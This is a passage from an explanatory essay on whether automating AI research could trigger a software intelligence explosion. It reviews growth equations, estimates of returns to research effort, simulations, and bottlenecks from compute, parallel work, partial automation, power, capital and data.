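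Other evidence suggests that filtering web text has limits. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which the best dataset had a claimed gain of 10×, but most of the common web datasets were within 3× of one another. Forethought mentions a paper that found that filtering helped at small scale but hurt at large scale, where a model with enough computation did best on unfiltered text. If that holds at the frontier, filtering becomes less useful with scale, unlike the Transformer, whose advantage grows.

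Developers can also make new data, either by paying experts to write it or by generating it with a stronger model, as in distillation. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason that running a model of fixed quality gets about 3× cheaper each year, since small models improve as the large models that teach them do. If so, the saving depends on larger training runs elsewhere, even though the small model itself uses little computation. His evidence on expert data is that companies spend billions of dollars a year on it. This spending shows that they expect the data to help their best models, but it doesn't measure how much the data reduces the computation they need.

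Data and algorithms are also hard to separate because a better algorithm can produce better synthetic data. For automated research, this distinction may matter less than whether AI can make the improvements. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering pre-training data gives a one-time boost, while post-training data might be easier to expand, partly because AI systems could help design the practice problems. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) expects data to slow an acceleration but not stop it.

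### Two equations for ability

Scale-dependent improvement has a large consequence for any attempt to improve AI with a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues show it with two simple equations. The usual one is:

C = A × T

Here C is an index of ability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training computation. Doubling either A or T doubles C, so better algorithms can always make up for missing chips. Their alternative is deliberately extreme:

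C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Better algorithms raise ability in the same way as before, but only until A reaches T. After that, there isn't enough computation to make use of them. With made-up units:

| A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
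| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the first four rows, T stays at 100 while algorithms improve a thousandfold. Ability also rises a thousandfold under the usual equation, but under the alternative it rises only tenfold and then stays at T², or 10,000. In the last row, ten times more computation raises ability a hundredfold under the alternative, because it also makes it possible to use existing algorithms that needed more computation.

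The two equations give identical results in the first two rows, and would keep doing so for as long as A was no larger than T. A long record of algorithms and computation rising together could therefore fit either equation, even though their predictions differ completely once the supply of chips stops growing. Under the alternative equation, if automated researchers invented brilliant methods in a month, much of the benefit would have to wait for new data centres.

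Cunningham and colleagues say the LSTM results show "conclusively" that the usual equation is wrong. That seems fair for its assumption that gains are the same at every scale. But the results don't prove the alternative is right, and the Transformer's 6.3× advantage at a tiny scale shows that a scale-dependent method can still help when computation is scarce. The correct equation is probably somewhere between the two, but existing experiments can't show where.

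### Whether researchers could find other methods

Past methods may have favoured large scale because researchers were looking for methods that did. Laboratories expected more chips every year, so they had good reason to seek methods that would work on larger training runs. They had no reason to seek methods that needed more computation than they would ever have, and they couldn't have tested them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the incentive would change if computation stopped growing. People or AI systems might then look for ways to get more from small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this response to incentives directed technical change. Because of it, rapid self-improvement on fixed computation might still be possible.

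Forethought explains why scale dependence might or might not slow progress when computation is fixed. If the future resembles the past, progress should be slower than the usual rates suggest, because those rates include the benefit of growing computing budgets. But each scale may also have its own pool of methods, in which case past rates are a poor guide. Researchers limited to 10^32 operations per training run might find many improvements that nobody could have noticed at 10^27. A larger scale also makes a good idea easier to recognise. At today's scale, for example, even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM.

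It is also unclear whether reasoning methods follow the same pattern. RLVR can only reinforce successes, so a model can't learn from it until it solves some of the problems, and small models trained this way level off sooner than large ones. Forethought thinks RLVR is probably scale-dependent but knows of no conclusive evidence.

Nobody has run a large research programme with a fixed amount of computation to see how fast it would progress. The closest thing is the GPT-2 contest, which suggests there was room to improve small models once people had a reason to try. But progress there was slower than most estimates of progress in the field as a whole, and the contestants could borrow ideas from laboratories with far more computation.

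## How automated research could feed back on its own speed

People did nearly all the research behind these past gains. If AI systems take over this work, each gain in efficiency lets the same chips do more research, which could bring the next gain sooner. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each gain tends to make the next one harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

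### An equation for discovery

Economists have a standard way to model this, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. With a constant θ to set the units, a common form is:

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) represents crowding. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers overnight makes discovery only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) represents how quickly good ideas run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

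g = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate of efficiency (A) falls as A rises. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent. To keep the growth rate constant, R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A. The return to research effort, which is the growth rate of A divided by that of R, is therefore λ ÷ β.

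Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that older industries, from farming to semiconductors, have needed ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. The same seems to hold for software when there is no feedback loop through AI.

### When AI supplies the effort

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. In the simplest version, doubling efficiency lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in the last equation gives:

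g = θ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, so that the return λ ÷ β is above 1, growth speeds up as efficiency rises. If the return is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate, and if it is below 1, growth slows down.

Take λ = 0.6 and two values of β. With β = 0.5 the return is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07. With β = 0.75 the return is 0.8, and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.15), or about 0.90. If the first doubling takes three months in both cases, the later ones take:

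| Doubling | Months it takes, β = 0.5 | Total months | Months it takes, β = 0.75 | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 5th | 2.3 | 13 | 4.5 | 19 |
| 10th | 1.6 | 22 | 7.6 | 50 |
| 20th | 0.8 | 34 | 22 | 192 |
| 40th | 0.2 | 42 | 173 | 1,725 |

With β = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.933 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take 3 × (1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + …) = 3 ÷ (1 − 0.933), or about 45 months, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. Nobody expects that to happen, but the equation could still describe a long stretch of progress before some limit is reached.

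With β = 0.75, each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the one before, and the total time has no upper limit. Efficiency keeps rising, but after 16 years it has doubled 20 times and the next doubling takes two years. Researchers describe this slowdown as the feedback fizzling out.

The two cases look fairly similar at first, so a measurement made during the first few doublings would have to be quite precise to tell them apart.

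### Whether the return is above one

Researchers can estimate the return from the period in which people did the work, by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects estimates of this kind. The best data are on image recognition, where Epoch AI used the number of researchers as its measure of effort and found a return of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for four other fields were:

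| Field | Return |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |

The image-recognition figure is about the compute needed for training, while the number of automated researchers a laboratory can run depends on the compute needed for inference. Inference efficiency may improve more slowly than training efficiency, which would weaken the feedback. But a laboratory can also use efficiency gains to train more capable automated researchers. Eth and Davidson think capability gains and better post-training together raise the return to between 1 and 4.

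They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because all of the data come from years when researchers had more computation every year, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips. They conclude that an acceleration on fixed hardware is "at least decently likely", but aren't confident either way.

A return above 1 would create a feedback loop only if research were automated. In an earlier report, Davidson put the historical return for computer hardware at about 7. Chips improved very quickly, but no such loop formed because they never replaced the engineers who designed them.

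Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that many estimates of the return on research effort assume efficiency has grown only 3× a year. If research effort also triples every year, 3× growth in efficiency gives a return of 1, while his own guess of 10× gives ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1. Accounting for scale-dependent improvements lowers the estimate, since some of the measured progress would disappear without larger training runs. Ho doesn't think the net effect is clear, and I see no way to settle it with the existing data.

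Progress could be fast for a while even if it eventually fizzles out. In Eth and Davidson's example, with a return of 0.7, efficiency first doubles in a month, and each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. The first five doublings take 300 days and multiply efficiency by 32. They guess that leading AI systems improve about this fast today with the help of extra chips, but in the example, AI would already be able to do all the research.

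### A simulation of how far and how fast

The return determines whether progress accelerates, but not its initial speed or how long the acceleration can last. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates all three. The simulation starts when a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This raises cognitive labour 900-fold, and the stock of chips stays the same from then on.

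They treat research as a combination of labour and computing power for experiments, each with a weight of 0.5. Since only labour grows, a doubling of AI labour raises the pace of progress by 2^(0.6 × 0.5), or about 1.23 times. The simulation picks random values for four inputs from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jump in the pace of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
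| Return to research effort at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room left for improvement, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent for parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial jump is far smaller than 900-fold because of crowding and the fixed supply of computing power. The paper's simple model gives 15×, and AI researchers' survey answers about hypothetical cases imply 10× to 28×. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

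They reach a return of 1.2 by adjusting the image-recognition estimate five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | Return afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for new methods at larger scales | 1.7 |
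| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

Each step in the estimate is debatable. For example, the scale adjustment multiplies by 9/16 because one study of image recognition found that the required computation halved every 9 months, while another, which held ability fixed, found that it halved every 16 months. Without this adjustment, the final figure would be well above 2.

Estimates of the room for improvement are even more speculative. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning, and assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations. Matching human learning would therefore reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 10,000, give or take a factor of 100. They guess that learning better than a human, for example by having far more data and skipping irrelevant subjects, could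 reduce it by a further factor of 10^4 to 10^10. In the simulation, the return falls steadily as efficiency rises and reaches zero at the limit, so any acceleration eventually ends.

These are the resulting probabilities:

| Progress at recent rates | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

"Progress" here means overall AI progress, including the part from more computation. The paper assumes that software accounts for half of it, so fitting three years of progress into one year requires six years' worth of software gains. Going from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took three years.

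Davidson and Houlden say these results should be trusted to one significant figure at most. They estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that progress accelerates at all after the initial jump, but this estimate follows almost directly from the range they chose for the return. They give equal weight to each doubling between 0.4 and 3.6, which puts 58 per cent of the probability above 1.

When we run their equations with all four inputs at the median, nearly all of the speed comes from the initial jump. Before automation, software doubles about every three months. A "doubling" here means any improvement worth as much as having twice as many AI researchers. The initial jump cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. Feedback then speeds progress up by only another 16 per cent, and after about eight doublings the return drops below 1 and progress slows. Software still doubles about 26 times in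 the first year, which would have taken six and a half years at the old pace. That amounts to slightly more than three years of overall progress.

A company could get most of the way to three years of progress in one year with a large initial jump and a return near 1, so a return above 1 isn't the main reason for that result. But Davidson and Houlden think ten years of progress in one year requires a return that stays favourable for a long time and limits more than ten orders of magnitude away.

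They also tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years in one rose to 32 per cent. They think it rose because this version starts earlier, with a higher return and more room for improvement, so the result doesn't show that a gradual start is more explosive in itself.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

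The worked case with β = 0.5 reaches infinity because its doublings get shorter without limit. Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that this is much harder to achieve than such equations suggest. The equations treat improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next. But a laboratory has to design and train a new system before that system can do any research. Ord calls this delay the "generation time".

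If the generation time never falls below one week, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date. Each one improves efficiency by a finite amount, so efficiency can't reach infinity by that date. With a fixed generation time, returns that would take efficiency to infinity in the continuous equation still make it grow faster than exponentially, but it stays finite.

A shrinking generation time isn't enough either, unless it shrinks quickly. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit. If each generation instead takes half as long as the last, infinitely many generations take 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or two years. Even a constant improvement per generation would then add up to infinity within those two years. Ord concludes that growth towards infinity depends much more on shortening the loop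 than on making each step bigger.

Training a leading model can take months, but Eth and Davidson suggest that laboratories could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten that time. After a 30-fold gain, for example, a company could finish training in a third of the time and still have ten times more effective compute for the new model. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, and their probabilities barely changed. This result is compatible with Ord's argument, because progress can be very fast for a year without accelerating toward infinity.

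Ord thinks generation times will reach a minimum. An AI agent might improve the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes a good researcher. Improving pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. If the generation time stops falling and each generation brings the same percentage gain, ability will grow exponentially at a constant rate, perhaps much faster than today's, until it reaches a limit.

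This makes an explosion hard to recognise while it is happening. A return above 1 today is some evidence for one, but whether growth heads for infinity depends on the whole future path, including how short the loop can get. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times. He also warns against taking too much comfort from his result, because if automation made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

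### Measuring the loop in today's systems

In the worked cases, doubling efficiency automatically doubled research effort. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with two links that someone could measure. Better algorithms raise a model's ability, and a more able model adds to research effort. With ability measured by the ECI, acceleration sustains itself if:

return to research effort × effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained per e-fold of efficiency > 1

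The effort gained per point is in natural-log units, like the e-folds, so 0.10 means a rise of roughly 10 per cent. In the simple model, the last two factors multiply to 1, so the condition is again that the return must exceed 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. They take the growth of efficiency from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which found 3× a year up to 2023, and assume that research effort has also grown 3× a year. Staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2× to 3× a year, and the number of chips about 3.3×. For the points gained per e-fold, they compare the ECI scores and training computation of many models and get 6.5. The condition becomes:

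1 × effort gained per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The effort gained per point must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. A year of better algorithms adds about 7 ECI points, so those points would have to triple research effort, as a year of hiring and buying chips does now. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. By this estimate, Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

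No study directly measures the effort gained per point, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from reports by Anthropic's engineers that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The calculation starts from no productivity gain because early coding tools had no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9 per cent per point. At the threshold, those 16 points would have raised research effort nearly twelvefold.

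The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average for the period. Engineers may overestimate their own gains, and speeding up their tasks raises total research effort by a smaller proportion, because research also needs chips for experiments. The calculation also mixes two models, taking the uplift from Mythos Preview and the 16 points from Opus 4.8.

### How firm the threshold is

The threshold of 15 per cent is uncertain too. If efficiency grows 10× a year, as Ho guesses, and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. But research effort may also be growing faster, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues kept the figure of 3× because they don't know how much laboratories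 spend on each part of research.

The observed rise in ECI scores gives a way to check these combinations. At 6.5 points per e-fold, growth of 3× a year in efficiency and 5× in training computation already predicts a faster rise than the actual 14 to 15 points a year, and 10× in efficiency would overshoot it by at least 10 points. If we subtract what computation should have added, the remainder is the yearly contribution of better algorithms:

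| ECI points per e-fold | Points a year from better algorithms | Threshold if effort grows 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.6 to 8.6 | 13% to 15% |
| 6.5 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 24% to 31% |

All of these thresholds are above 9 per cent, so the conclusion that the loop has been too weak still holds under this check. That result depends on the ECI responding to better algorithms in the same way as to more computation, and scale-dependent improvements give reason to doubt that it does.

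The calculation also leaves out other loops. Better models help make inference cheaper, so the same chips can run more automated researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that this could start a self-sustaining acceleration even if the main loop alone could not, though they think the inference loop is currently weak. Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. That loop already operates inside AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues expect economic feedback to be slower and leave it out of their numbers.

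The main weakness of the 9 per cent figure is that it is an average over more than a year, while the condition depends on the gain from the next point. Productivity might have risen only 1.5-fold over the first ten points, then reached fourfold over the last six. The average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last six points would have added about 16 per cent, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has probably been rising, though nobody has measured how fast.

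Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who helped write the paper, work at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. In a METR note, they call the calibration "very loose" and say the link from ability to algorithmic progress is the model's most uncertain part. They don't think the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

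## What could hold the acceleration back

The growth equations assume that more research effort always means faster discovery. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) put average estimates from three fields of AI research into such an equation and find that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if the growing difficulty of new ideas were the only obstacle. But laboratories also need chips for experiments, ways to divide up the work, and outside supplies of power, money and data.

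### Chips for experiments

AI researchers usually have to run experiments to find out whether an idea works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. If the company had suddenly gained a million automated researchers but no more chips, many of them would have been unable to test their ideas.

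How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. One equation, the constant-elasticity production function, covers both cases:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computation, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and α is the weight on computation. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero and K stays fixed, Y cannot rise above a certain level, however much labour is added.

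Take ρ = −0.2, with K fixed at 1 and both weights at one half. As L grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, so the bracket shrinks towards 0.5. The pace therefore approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's. Other values of ρ give very different ceilings:

| Growth in labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3.2× | 3.0× | 2.8× | 2.4× |
| 1,000× | 32× | 18× | 10× | 4.9× |
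| 100,000× | 316× | 66× | 20× | 5.5× |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 1,024× | 32× | 5.7× |

Tom Davidson does this calculation in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and rounds the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 to 30×. He was responding to Epoch AI, which had used a value of about −0.4 from American manufacturing to argue that an acceleration with a fixed supply of chips would soon end. Economists' estimates for various industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2× and 100×. Davidson and Houlden's simulation in the previous section assumed ρ = 0, so it had no such ceiling.

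### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this inside AI companies. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They express the result as the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

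Their method relies on prices. If computation becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 2 per cent more of it per employee, σ is 2. Companies that need the two inputs in fixed proportions wouldn't change the ratio, so σ would be zero.

The first estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes researchers and computation strong substitutes. But as leading models get bigger, a convincing test may need a bigger experiment. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they calculated by dividing its research computation by its training computation. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

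The results conflict because computation got cheaper relative to staff while large experiments got more expensive. Wages made up a shrinking share of spending over the period, so it looks as if companies were replacing staff with cheaper computation. But training runs grew faster than the price of computation fell, so each near-frontier experiment cost more. The shrinking wage share could therefore mean that companies kept paying for experiments because they couldn't do without them.

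The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computation, so they assumed it was one third of training computation in every company and every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they want to measure. The estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computation went to experiments implies a ratio of nine to one, not one to three. If the assumed ratio is wrong by the same factor throughout, σ isn't biased, but it would be if the true ratio changed over the decade.

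Whitfill and Wu's condition for explosive growth depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the return to research effort must exceed 1, which is the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1 and computation has a weight of one half, the return must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, efficiency can explode on fixed chips only if new ideas get easier to find as the field advances. In that case, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

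### Why AI research may differ from a factory

Davidson thinks estimates from manufacturing exaggerate the problem. Most of them come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a thousandfold increase. They also measure labour by headcount, which ignores how good each worker is. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a company whose staff were all as good as its best employee would make progress six times as fast as one whose staff were all as good as its median employee.

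Estimates over longer periods also put ρ closer to zero. Charles Jones, who proposed the equation for discovery, has suggested that industries need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. A factory might take years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

Davidson also points out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, however, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment and for a leading training run equally, so the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't change. Davidson replies that this number has been falling for ten years, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed down. That is good evidence against a strict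 need for near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence about a future in which training runs stop growing, because past researchers also gained from scale-dependent improvements, and those gains would stop.

Finally, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10× implausible, because with unlimited labour a laboratory could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every program it uses. He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. But the height of the ceiling is what the two sides disagree about, and his view of it comes from his own reasoning and from talking to AI researchers. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

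Overall, he estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective compute for training could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new chips. He says the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference early on. That is true for the first tenfold increase in labour, but at a thousandfold increase −0.2 gives 10× and 0 gives 32×.

### How many researchers can work at once

A laboratory with enough chips for its experiments might still be unable to use all its AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. If an AI system uses 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work, that is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that systems as good as human experts would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

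In the usual equation, where research effort R enters as R^λ, crowding wastes some of the added labour but never all of it. With λ = 0.6, a million times more researchers make discovery about 4,000 times as fast, and another million-fold increase multiplies the speed by about 4,000 again. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. He imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they have to find a change, make it and test it before they know what to try next.

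Trammell therefore adds a second input, which he calls parallelization technology. It consists of the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at the same time, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Effective research effort is either the raw effort or the amount these tools can handle, whichever is smaller. Human research teams have rarely been large enough to reach this limit, so we can't tell from past data where it is.

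Trammell sees two obstacles to unlimited parallel work in AI. First, every training run includes calculations that must wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more runs without making any single run faster. Second, researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating work. AI systems have an advantage in this because new copies can start with everything the others know, but copies of one model tend to share its blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

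What happens after automation then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual equations still hold.
- If it improves more slowly than effort but faster than the technology under study, an explosion still happens, only later.
- If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

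This casts doubt on the tenfold speed-up in a year and a half. The estimates of λ behind it average 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes discovery 2.6 times as fast. That seems unlikely to hold for millions of researchers working at once. Growing computation probably accounts for part of the figure, as with the earlier estimates of the return.

Trammell proposes an experiment to find the limit. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of the small GPT-2 model used in the programming contest, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. The fixed time helps distinguish wasted parallel work from the growing difficulty of further progress. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit rises.

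METR has already run AI agents on that problem. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first, then made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. But this doesn't answer Trammell's question, because the agents may have run out of easy ideas.

Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. Automated researchers could become smarter as well as more numerous, and better judgement about what to try would mean a project needs fewer attempts. Laboratories can also work around slow training runs by repeatedly improving an existing model through post-training, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

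### Speeding up only part of the work

AI systems are likely to improve some parts of model training much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues show why this could produce a growth spurt that soon ends. Suppose training requires two processes whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose each process costs 50 units of computation at the start and AI can improve only the second:

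| Gain in process 2 | Cost of process 1 | Cost of process 2 | Total | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 | 1× |
| 2× | 50 | 25 | 75 | 1.33× |
| 10× | 50 | 5 | 55 | 1.82× |
| 100× | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 1.98× |
| Unlimited | 50 | 0 | 50 | 2× |

At first, a 1 per cent gain in process 2 raises overall efficiency by about 0.5 per cent. After a tenfold gain, process 2 accounts for only 9 per cent of the cost, so another 1 per cent gain raises overall efficiency by only about 0.09 per cent. Even if AI is improving process 2 faster than ever by then, each gain adds little to overall efficiency.

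A spurt can also end because one process nears its own limit, for example when a program already uses most of a chip's capacity. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making inference faster, and least where it takes many, such as in designing new model architectures. AI could therefore speed up the work that is easiest to measure much more than it speeds up overall progress.

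The acceleration may continue after one spurt ends. In the example, the 2× limit disappears once AI can also improve process 1. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Their result is theoretical, and Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

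### Power, capital and data

So far the stock of chips has been fixed, but in practice it grows every year, which helps both training and experiments. That growth may slow down. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing hardware adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result:

| What the company must do | Investment | Time needed |
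|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Investors are unlikely to spend a trillion dollars at once on something so uncertain. They prefer to see the returns on one step before paying for the next, so longer projects mean fewer steps per decade. When Epoch AI made its estimate, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of hardware, and its value was growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer projects would delay it to about 2035.

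Companies can sometimes build much faster than this. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes up to two years. But spending can't outgrow the economy forever, and Cunningham and colleagues list "running out of GDP" as one reason computation might become scarce. Local opposition can also stop construction.

The ECI figures from earlier sections give a rough forecast of progress with slower growth in computation. Assume that each e-fold of effective compute is worth 5.3 ECI points, which fits the recent trend:

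| Yearly growth in training computation | Yearly growth in efficiency | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 14 |
| 2× | 3× | 9.5 |
| None | 3× | 5.8 |
| None | 1.9× | 3.4 |

The last row accounts for improvement that depends on scale by using the slower rate that Forethought calculated for a fixed budget. If training computation stopped growing, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 15× a year to keep ability rising at its present rate. To make up the difference, automated research would have to produce results about 2.5 times as fast as in the third row, or about four times as fast as in the last. A substantial speed-up from automation could therefore be offset by a slowdown in chips, leaving the overall trend much as it is now.

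Data may run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress. Mathematics and programming depend less on it because RLVR trains models on problems with checkable answers. AI research has the same advantage, since an agent can test a change and see whether it helped. Progress may be slower in biology and other fields where answers come from slow or expensive experiments. A shortage of data could therefore leave AI systems much better at improving AI than at other useful work.

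### Revenue as a source of chips

Once revenue from better models pays for more chips and data, the supply of chips depends partly on AI progress itself. Growth becomes explosive if this economic feedback and the feedback through research are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, meaning that growth in the model becomes infinite.

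If each ECI point raises research effort by 9 per cent, as in the previous section, the loop through research has a strength of about 0.6. It would need to exceed 1 to sustain an acceleration alone. In the extended model of Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of the loops add up, so the economic loops would have to contribute more than about 0.4. Checking whether they do requires estimates of five more elasticities, including how much extra output a gain in ability produces, and there is little direct evidence for most of them.

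AI companies' revenue has grown about 3× a year, but outside investors fund most of their spending. Companies can therefore spend more than they earn, but they can lose that funding if investors lose confidence. Even when they have the money, they still have to wait for data centres and chip factories to be built.

### Slower, shorter or later

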